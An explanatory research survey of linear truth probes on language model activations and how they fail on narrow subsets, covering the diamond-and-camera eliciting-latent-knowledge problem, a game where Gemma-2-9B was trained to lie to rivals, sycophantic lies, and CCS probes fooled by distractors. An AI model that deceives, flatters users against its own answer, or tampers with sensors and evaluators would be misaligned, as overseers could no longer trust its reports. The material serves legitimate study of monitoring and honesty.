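# Detecting a Truth Feature That Is Wrong Only on a Narrow Subset of Inputs

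## Truth probes and errors confined to one subject

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a statement to classify that statement as true or false. Researchers build such probes because a model's written answers are an imperfect guide to what it has learned. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate human text can repeat common misconceptions, and that one trained on human ratings can produce errors the raters miss. A probe might avoid both problems because it uses the model's internal computation instead of its answers. But a probe can be right about nearly every test statement and still be wrong about almost everything in one narrow area, such as drug doses for infants, and those errors will barely lower its average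 score.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. The vectors it computes at each layer are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the last token can hold information about the whole sentence. Researchers usually read that vector.

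Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow what is now a common recipe. They feed the model sentences with known labels, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They save the vector *h* at the closing full stop, subtract the average vector *μ* of the training set, and fit

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot (h - \mu)).$$

Here *w* is a list of 4,096 weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The function *σ* maps that total to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0, without changing the language model. The probe is linear because it computes only a weighted sum before applying *σ*, and *w* is a direction in the space of activations. The probe receives only the vector, not the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards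 for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

Much of the interest in a single "truth direction" goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which found that true and false versions of simple, uncontroversial sentences separate along a line in the activations of larger Llama-2 models. The paper's probe, *w*, is the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones, so it needs no iterative fitting.

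Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without labels, using contrast pairs. They wrote out each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No", so that one text in each pair was true and the other false. Their method searches for a direction along which the two texts' scores add up to 1 and lie far apart. It averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. The method does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored it with whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

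Probes are usually scored by accuracy or by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, given some cut-off such as 0.5. AUROC doesn't use a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a probe whose scores all shift together can keep a high AUROC and still give bad verdicts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports such a shift in a probe trained on plain text. When the statements appeared in a chat format, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.92, but its scores had moved by an offset.

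Whether a probe adds anything to the model's own confidence depends on the data. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared the two on the half of each dataset where the model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 39% of those confident answers were wrong, and the probes beat the model's confidence by a median of 0.18 or 0.30 AUROC, depending on the fitting method. So probes are most useful where the model is confidently wrong, but an undetected fault in the probe would also do the most harm there, because the model's confidence doesn't indicate an error.

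### The divergence set

Any signal in the activations that someone puts forward as the model's representation of truth is a candidate feature. Its divergence set is the collection of inputs on which it systematically departs from the truth, and the divergence mass *p* is the share of all inputs that falls in that set. Let *q* be the error rate inside the set and *b* the background error rate, meaning the share of ordinary, scattered mistakes outside it. The overall error rate is then

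$$E = (1-p)\,b + p\,q.$$

A probe's errors form a divergence set only if they are systematic. If a probe misjudges 2% of statements with no pattern, those are background errors. A probe that gets one small subject backwards has a divergence set even if its total error rate is lower. The mass of this set depends on where the inputs come from. Statements about infant dosing might be one in a thousand in a general test set and one in ten on a children's ward.

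A candidate feature that agrees with truth on most inputs may represent something else, in which case it is only truth-like. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) distinguishes carrying information about a thing from representing it. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink because it does not guide any behaviour related to ink. Likewise, a probe may predict truth from activations that the model itself does not use as a marker of truth.

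### Why a probe might err on one subject

A probe may do badly on statements about an obscure subject because the model does not know the answers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no stored knowledge for a probe to find. A two-way probe must still classify the statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that such a probe could classify statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", with high confidence. A score near 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is poor.

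If a model knows nothing about a subject, a truth probe should get about half its verdicts there wrong, with an AUROC near 0.5, unless some other cue affects them. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that the truth signal tends to depend on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on patterns in the generated answer when it doesn't.

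Another possibility is that the model believes something false. "Belief" here means what the model treats as true, and researchers need a working test for it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the stance that the ordinary assistant takes consistently across five sampled answers when it has no incentive to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) similarly looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions. If a belief is false, a probe that detects it accurately will be wrong about the world. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that, on multiple-choice questions, truth probes lean towards false facts that researchers have trained into a model.

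Models can make similar errors without anyone planting them. The name "Barack Obama" often occurs near "Chicago" in training text, and this association can produce the correct completion that he studied in Chicago or the false one that he was born there. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted a model's wrong answers by how much the output changed when they blocked attention from the subject's name. On a Llama model, existing detectors distinguished errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 when the wrong answers depended little on the name, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when a learned association caused the errors. The result suggests that recalling a falsehood and recalling a fact produce similar internal states, though one wrong completion is weaker evidence of belief than a stable stance would be.

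The high scores on ungrounded answers may come from detecting failed recall, which does not help determine which statements on an obscure subject are true. Ungrounded errors and errors from association also tend to occur on different subjects. For the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of the model's answers were ungrounded errors. For the most-viewed, 34% were ungrounded errors and another 14% were errors from association.

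The remaining explanation is that the model has the right answer but the probe reads some other property. In one test, von Klinski and colleagues pose a problem such as "What is 7+6?", tell the model to answer in square brackets, and then compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on the truth of plain statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary scored an AUROC of 0.07, close to complete reversal. Ignorance of simple sums can hardly explain that. The probe's direction seems to depend a good deal on whether an answer follows instructions. Wording may have a similar effect. In a published result on Llama-2-13B, a probe trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" got 7% right on "x is smaller than y". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares this result with a classifier that used only the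 words and got 0%.

Each explanation calls for a different fix. If the model lacks the knowledge, no probe can extract it. A false belief requires correcting the model or checking it against outside facts. A better probe helps only if the current one reads the wrong property. The error rate on the subject cannot by itself distinguish a false belief from a misdirected probe, because *q* can be close to 1 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires independent evidence about what the model treats as true.

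### A probe that is wrong on 100 statements in 100,000

Suppose a probe is tested on 100,000 statements, half of them true, and misjudges 2% of the statements at random. It makes 2,000 errors, so its accuracy is 98.0%. Now suppose it also misjudges every statement in a slice, a subset defined by a shared property, which here consists of 100 statements on a single subject. In the notation above, *p* = 0.1%, *b* = 2% and *q* = 100%. The probe makes 1,998 errors outside the slice and 100 inside it, 2,098 in all, so its accuracy is 97.9%.

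Overall accuracy falls by *p*(*q* − *b*), just under a tenth of a percentage point. A random test set of 1,000 statements will contain about one from the slice. AUROC is no more sensitive. If the slice is also half true and half false, only about 0.2% of all true–false pairs include a statement from it, so the overall AUROC can fall by at most 0.002, even if the AUROC within the slice is 0.

So far every error counts the same. Let an ordinary error cost 1 unit and an error in the slice 1,000. The expected loss per statement becomes

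$$(1-p)\,b \times 1 + p\,q \times 1{,}000 = 0.01998 + 1 \approx 1.02,$$

compared with 0.04 for the original probe, whose 2% of scattered errors would include about two in the slice. Loss has gone up about 25-fold.

| Probe | Errors outside slice | Errors in slice | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% errors everywhere | 1,998 | 2 | 98.0% | 3,998 |
| 2% outside, all wrong in slice | 1,998 | 100 | 97.9% | 101,998 |
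| 2.098% errors everywhere | about 2,096 | about 2 | 97.9% | about 4,194 |
| Coin toss | 49,950 | 50 | 50.0% | 99,950 |

The second and third rows have the same accuracy, but their costs differ by a factor of 24. The coin toss is an even stronger reason not to rely on average accuracy. It can't distinguish true statements from false ones, yet its cost is slightly lower than that of the 97.9% probe because it gets half of the statements where errors cost the most right.

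The factor of 1,000 is an assumption, but errors commonly differ in how much harm they do. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a slip in a practice algebra problem with a wrong medication dose. It assigns a severity score to each of 15,000 questions. To set the scores, language models picked out, from groups of four, the questions where failure would matter most and least, and human annotations on a selection served as a check. Of the 20 models tested, Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 all answered between 60% and 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but their utility scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.757, 0.820 and 0.748. Some of that gap comes from how well each model declined unanswerable questions, not from the severity of its errors. Lei and colleagues also prove that two systems can have equal accuracy and unequal utility when errors differ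 in severity.

Their analysis gives a rule for when a system should answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* and needlessly declining loses 2, the system should answer only if its chance of being right is at least (*L* − 2)/(1 + *L*). For *L* = 10 that is 73%, and for *L* = 1,000 it is 99.7%. This caution is sensible, but it gives little protection against a reversed slice if the probe's wrong scores there are also high-confidence.

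### Why the costly statements may be the divergent ones

A truth probe's errors need not fall on the inputs where mistakes do the most harm, but there are reasons to expect them to, and the best documented is that those inputs are rare. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 on those without one. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the easy cases dominated the average, while the untreated patients were the ones in danger. The model was an image classifier, but the same statistics apply to truth probes. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) proves, for linear models with the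 same kind of logistic loss that many probes use, that there are data distributions on which ordinary training drives accuracy on the worst subclass towards zero as the rare subclasses shrink. This happens because ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a rare subclass contributes very little.

Training or testing a probe also requires knowing which statements are true, and Herrmann and Levinstein observe that this restricts the data to well-settled claims. That excludes much of economics, forecasts of world events and any science still in dispute, where people would most like a probe's reading. On settled claims, "true" coincides with "accepted by the scientific community" and "easy to verify online", so a probe that tracked one of those properties instead of truth would pass. When people do label hard cases, they often make mistakes. In a bone and joint X-ray collection that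 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, the original labels identified only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease, and the model's AUROC on that group was 0.76, against 0.91 overall.

High-stakes questions also tend to come with pressure to answer in a certain way, from a user with a firm opinion or an institution with a preferred position. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) collected cases in which a model dropped its original answer after a user claimed expertise and stated a different one. Truth probes trained on other material scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these cases. *Not One Belief* (2026) applied a fixed probe throughout conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and found that the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept after the user spoke again. If a model adopts a user's wrong answer about a dose, the reading of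 such a probe may shift toward that answer too.

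## Why the training data cannot show which feature a probe has found

When two properties have the same label on every training example, fitting a probe to those labels cannot tell them apart. If a property matches the truth everywhere except on infant drug doses, and no training statement is about infant doses, a probe that reads this property fits the data exactly as well as one that reads truth. Held-out statements from the same collection don't help, because the two properties match on those too. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known account of the problem, using the example of an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond.

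### The diamond and the camera

The system runs a vault full of sensors and actuators. Its predictor takes recent camera video and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to a human judge. Some will look good even though the diamond isn't safe, because a fake diamond or a doctored camera can produce the same picture. The predictor's internal computation must still reflect the tampering somewhere, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera would record afterwards.

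A natural way to get this information is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A reporter is much like a truth probe, though it may be a larger network. People label episodes simple enough that they can be sure what happened. The developers train the reporter on those labels and hope that it will also answer correctly in episodes people can't follow.

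Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. For simplicity, they assume that the predictor and the human each make inferences with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human's has one for where the diamond is. The first reporter, the direct translator, searches the points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to its location. The second, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and computes what a person who saw them would conclude.

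The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two cases that illustrate the difference. The table below adds a third case, a visible theft.

| What happened | Video | Human's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond is safe | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Thief takes it and doctors the camera | Diamond | Safe (wrong) | Stolen | Safe (wrong) |

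The reporters differ only in the last row, where the human is wrong. If the training set contains no such episodes, the reporters have the same loss, so the labels favour neither. The human simulator's divergence set then has zero mass in training, however large it is in use. If the training set includes a few such episodes with the wrong human label, the labels favour the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. More data of the same quality would then strengthen the bias towards the simulator.

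Better labels rule out some bad reporters, but not all of them. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the episode. An operator who exploits software vulnerability number 9 knows it, while an observer who happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer therefore gets some training labels wrong. A reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 vulnerabilities a person could think of, gets them right but still fails when an attack depends on physics that no human knows. Christiano and colleagues also consider operators with AI assistants that do science for them. The bad reporter then simulates the best understanding that people and their assistants can reach, and it fails only when an attack depends on something beyond that understanding.

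### Why extra sensors leave the problem in place

Another remedy is for the developers to show the labeller readings from a second set of sensors, either newly installed or held back, that the predictor never had to predict. This would expose a reporter that simulates someone watching the first camera. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that a reporter could predict the readings of all the sensors and compute what a person would conclude from the full set, which may take little extra computation. An AI system could often work out that the extra sensors exist, either from seeing them or from knowing how the developers have behaved before.

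Some tampering would also escape every sensor. In one deliberately extreme example, tiny machines take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies that react to any test as the originals would. Experiments run afterwards have a further weakness if the AI system designs them, because running an experiment can cause the tampering it seems to uncover. The experiment would then produce evidence of tampering even if there had been none before.

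These are worst-case arguments. The Alignment Research Center claims only that such failures are possible and doesn't estimate how probable they are. Independent sensors may well catch the tampering that real systems attempt, but the worst case has proved hard to rule out in theory. The organisation held a contest for solutions, received 197 proposals and described counterexamples to the main families, which covered about 90% of the entries. One proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. For example, a screen might go up in front of the camera a little faster in each of a series of thefts. Once it goes up between two frames, the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", though the two latest thefts are almost identical. The counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" changes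 the predictor's internal state very little but changes the meaning a lot. The direct translator's answers would then jump, so it would be penalised instead of the human simulator.

### One probe with two names

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a small game in which the ambiguity of the imaginary vault example is exact and measurable. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model must give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It replies with one letter, and the code that links letters to values changes on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

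| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a probe on ally trials only, with the true bit as the label. The prescribed answer matches the true bit on those trials, so fitting a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels and produce the same weights. The researcher could call the resulting probe either a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

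The two names make opposite predictions about rival trials. Every trial with bit 1 has prescribed answer 0 there and the reverse, so two trials that the probe ranks correctly for the true bit are in the wrong order for the prescribed answer:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

This follows from the labels, whatever the model computes, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.01 for truth has an AUROC of 0.99 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu checked the relationship on 751 combinations of experimental configuration and layer, mainly to test the code, and the largest deviation was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A score far below 0.5 is not enough to show that a model has hidden or lost the truth, although some researchers have read it that way.

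The main experiment used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B. The model gained 1 point for giving an ally a true answer and lost 1 for a false one. With a rival, it gained 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a true one. The trained model answered falsely on every evaluated rival trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had a mean AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, with a standard deviation of 0.005 over three training runs. Jayabahu then fitted a probe on ally and rival trials together, again labelled with the true bit. On the same held-out activations, this probe had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs.

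Reversing the first probe's scores would also have ranked the rival trials almost perfectly, but it would have ranked the ally trials backwards. The second probe cannot be a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role either, because the true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, and no weighted sum of the two reproduces that pattern. The activations must therefore have contained further information about the bit.

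Because of aliasing, the training data do not determine which property a probe will follow. In the Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials by truth in the middle layers, but the ranking reversed in the late layers. In one run, its AUROC fell from 0.354 at layer 26 to 0.008 at layer 27, out of 42 layers. The labels and the fitting method were the same at every layer. Ally-fitted probes also had different AUROCs, 0.056 and 0.815, in two models trained from the same version of Llama-3.1-8B with different step and batch sizes. The second model had not learned to lie according to the bit and gave rivals the same answer every time.

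In a further experiment, Jayabahu told Llama-3.1-8B, without the game training, to lie to rivals, using 15 wordings of the instruction. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials with a particular wording and another on ally trials with a reference wording, then froze the second probe's weights. Both probes classified held-out ally trials with the first wording perfectly, so more ally data would not have separated them. On rival trials with that wording, their AUROCs for truth were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. This is perhaps unsurprising, since about 350 training trials leave many possible settings for 4,096 weights.

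Across the 14 other wordings, refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. A researcher who refits the probe for each prompt could therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. But freezing the probe does not always work. Frozen probes from the original game fell as low as 0.282 on a version where the model had to infer the bit, while probes fitted on that version reached 1.000.

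### When the labels nearly coincide

Most real data will have some examples on which two properties differ, though perhaps very few. Jayabahu works this out for a common kind of deception probe, which researchers train to distinguish a prompt that asks for honesty from one that asks for deception. The label records the instruction, but people want to know whether the model lied. If both instructions are equally common, then on trials where the deceptive one calls for a lie, the two labels agree at the rate

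$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right],$$

where each *d* is the model's rate of lying under that instruction. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on about 78.5%. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions perfectly, and the labels agreed on all of them.

Only a share 1 − *γ* of the trials can distinguish between the two interpretations of the probe. If a test needs at least 25 such trials, it needs about 100 trials in total when *γ* is 0.75 and 2,500 when *γ* is 0.99. When *γ* is 1, no number of trials is enough. A model that almost always follows instructions produces clean training data, but for the same reason that data gives almost no evidence about which feature the probe has found.

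### What the mixed probe does and does not establish

The mixed-fit probe's perfect score shows that a linear probe could still recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. That probe had about 700 training examples against roughly 350 for the ally-fitted one, and Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers. The system prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In the version where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a mixed-fit probe on one Gemma model stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model in that version lied reliably, so the experiment did not reproduce the central case.

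Recovering the bit also does not show that the model uses it. Adding the mixed-fit direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. All of these results come from one game with one-letter answers, and Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the low deception-probe scores other researchers have reported.

Mixed fitting's most important practical limitation is that it needs labelled examples of lying. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught in a lie may have none. The vault's developers have the same problem, because they don't know what happened in the episodes they most need to label.

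### Consistency without labels

If human labels cause the trouble, one response is to do without them. The contrast-pair method of Burns and colleagues, called contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies instead on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It first subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" texts and of the "No" texts from their own group, so that the last word alone no longer separates them. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probe's scores for the two texts in a pair, training minimises the average over questions of

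$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the scores add up to 1. On its own it would allow a useless probe that always gives 0.5, so the second term pushes the lower score towards 0. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model were likely to meet these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let *h* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss becomes (*h* − *h*)², which is zero. The second term is also zero because one of the two scores is always 0.

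The feature that CCS finds could also be one that gives the correct answer on every subject except infant dosing, where it reverses every answer. Reversed answers still obey the rule about negation, since each "Yes" and "No" have simply changed places. The CCS loss therefore does not protect against a feature that is wrong only on a narrow divergence set.

A second theorem covers probes with scores between 0 and 1. For any such probe and any set of questions, suppose both scores on those questions are replaced with 1 minus themselves. The sum *p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1 changes sign, so its square stays the same. The original second term of the loss can change, but Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetrical version that does not. The replacement therefore flips the probe's classifications on the chosen questions without changing this version of the loss.

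The theorems prove that these faulty probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can pick out "even number of letters" only if the model's activations happen to encode that property linearly. Whether training favours truth over the available alternatives is an empirical question.

Farquhar and colleagues added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes were supposed to detect whether each review was positive, but their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many CCS probes separated the two words perfectly instead, in runs that differed only in the probe's random starting weights. The same thing happened with a more natural distraction, the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert everyone copies.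 The probes predicted Alice's opinion of each film rather than the review's sentiment.

In a third experiment, on sorting short texts by topic, every prompt contained the same description of Alice's outlook, which implied an opinion about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes followed her opinion on texts about companies but did fairly well on the other topics. This result comes closest to the narrow failure discussed here, and it arose without any label errors.

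### Prominent features and lopsided data

Researchers have tried to repair CCS since its introduction in 2022. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) observes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be truth. It proposes sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that this method did not appreciably improve accuracy when they added a distracting opinion to maths problems.

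Their study tested a wider range of methods. Some were unsupervised, including CCS, a probe along the direction of greatest variation, and prompting with the model's own earlier answers as examples. Others were "easy-to-hard" methods, which train a probe on correct labels for simple statements about which number is larger and then apply it to harder tasks. The study used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B before any training as assistants.

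One task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. Canavan and colleagues added a remark that a professor had given the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution had extra punctuation instead, and within 2 when one was in a different tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most prominent of the three features to the model. That is plausible, but the main evidence for this ranking is the same drops in accuracy that it is meant to explain.

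Naming the right property in the prompt did not reliably help. In a set of political statements, factual correctness and political leaning were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about correctness, the predictions of nearly every method matched political leaning better, the exception being one kind of ensemble. The easy-to-hard probe, which had learned from correct labels, also failed. When the prompt asked whether a news comment was sexually explicit, the predictions of almost every method matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

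Rare cases are a separate problem. A probe would be most useful when malicious actions are rare, and data from a working system might contain only a handful among thousands of harmless ones. Canavan and colleagues took sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware, and varied the share of safe sequences in the training set. When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, no method that trained on the set exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which never used the set, reached 0.87 on the 70B model but only 0.67 on the 8B model. On the 8B model, CCS could reach 0.75 with a balanced set.

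Aliasing offers a partial explanation. If every claim in the training set is correct, every text ending in "Yes" is true and every text ending in "No" is false. Subtracting each group's average to remove the effect of the last word should therefore also remove much of the difference in truth. As expected, CCS did significantly worse on the maths problems after training only on correct solutions. By the same argument, it should also have done worse after training only on incorrect solutions, but it did as well as with balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and have no explanation for it.

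Another test mixed the maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no correct answer and should get middling scores. The unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods gave these judgements scores about as extreme as those for the maths. So a confident score does not show that an input resembles the probe's training data.

The tests leave out methods that retrain the model itself, and some of the mixtures are artificial. Even so, the tests show a difficulty with any unsupervised method. Such methods are mainly useful for questions that nobody has reliable answers to, so nobody would notice if a method failed on them.

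### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the informal argument about the vault into a theorem. It describes the training environment as a causal graph of variables, including the AI system's answer and its reward. An answer is truthful if it gives a variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. A system is robustly capable on a set of situations if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward in every one.

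The first result is that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system is an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answers the evaluator would accept. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because they have no pattern to learn.

The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make a mistake in at least one situation outside the training set. If the training method also does not select between systems that are robustly capable on the training situations, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

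The proof compares a reward for true answers with a reward for matching the evaluator. In training the evaluator is always right, so the two rewards favour the same answers. A system that aims to match the evaluator everywhere therefore earns full reward in training, but it gives the evaluator's wrong answer in the situation outside training. The proof has the same structure as the ally trials, with the evaluator's verdict in place of the prescribed answer.

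Several assumptions make the problem easier than it might be in reality:

- The system and its developers share the same variables, so "the diamond" means the same thing to both. Christiano and colleagues regard a mismatch here as a central difficulty.
- Every question asks for the value of one of those variables.
- The system makes no mistakes about what it observes.

The first result also requires that the system's answers affect its reward only directly, and that the best answers depend on conditions in the environment.

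The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, as far as the developers can tell, the training might produce either system. The conclusion is therefore about what may happen, with no estimate of how often. Real training methods can favor some kinds of solution over others, and the theorem would not apply to a method that reliably favored honest systems. Farquhar and colleagues make the corresponding point about probes, and add that there is no robust argument that such biases lead to the right feature.

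More data can also distinguish two particular features that fit the original data equally well, as the mixed fit did in the ally-and-rival game. But even with correct labels for one divergence set, the theorem applies to any situation in which the evaluator would still make mistakes.

The theorem covers training methods that depend only on a system's behaviour. Two systems can give identical answers in training but compute them differently, and a method that examines the computation might tell them apart. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work use feedback from interpretability methods, which study a model's internal workings.

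Fitting a probe to internal activations does not by itself solve the problem, because the labels still select the probe, and Jayabahu's two probes read the same activations. An internal method has to supply evidence that the labels do not, such as whether a candidate feature depends on the variables that represent the diamond or only on those that represent the picture. Such evidence can also mislead. Several entrants to the contest proposed penalising a reporter that draws on too much of the predictor's computation, but the Alignment Research Center replied that working out what a person would believe may sometimes take fewer activations than working out what happened.

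Two other approaches do not require choosing the right feature from the training data alone. Burns has proposed listing a model's truth-like features and comparing them. Anomaly detection looks for inputs on which the model reaches its answer in an unusual way.

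## Subjects and situations where truth probes have failed

Aliasing explains how a probe can fail on a subject that its training data left out, but only experiments can show which subjects cause failures. By late 2026, researchers had tested truth probes on many kinds of statements and lies. Probes trained on plain facts usually work on other plain facts, fiction and simple logic. They do badly when a user pressures the model towards an answer, when the model falsely denies knowing something, and when checking a statement takes several steps.

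### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares the widest range of statement types. Ying and colleagues built sets of five kinds of true and false statements and trained a separate linear probe on each kind.

| Kind of truth | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
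| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information "is not wrong" | The same act "is wrong" |

Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the statements, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. That left about 1,200 of each kind, half of them true. The ethical set instead has 4,000 short descriptions from an older dataset. Some false versions add "not", while others change a number or use a wrong name, so a probe can't succeed by spotting one kind of edit.

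The main tests used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with activations averaged over the tokens of the reply. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out statements of its own kind and transferred well to the other four kinds. A probe trained on definitions, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on two new sets of lies.

One set contains the sycophantic lies mentioned earlier, in which a model abandons its own answer for one preferred by a user who claims to be an expert. Llama did this on 8.5% of multiple-choice science questions. Each of these cases is paired with one that has the same question and user biography, but in which the user prefers the option Llama had chosen on its own. Llama agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish them by detecting agreement. It has to detect whether the answer matches the one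 Llama gave when no user had stated a preference.

Some of these switches may not be lies. An unsure model might reasonably defer to a physics professor, and Llama did switch more often when it had been less confident. But the results hardly changed when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that Llama had first answered correctly. A probe trained on sycophantic answers detected new ones with an AUROC above 0.95. The activations evidently differ between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers in a way that probes for plain facts miss.

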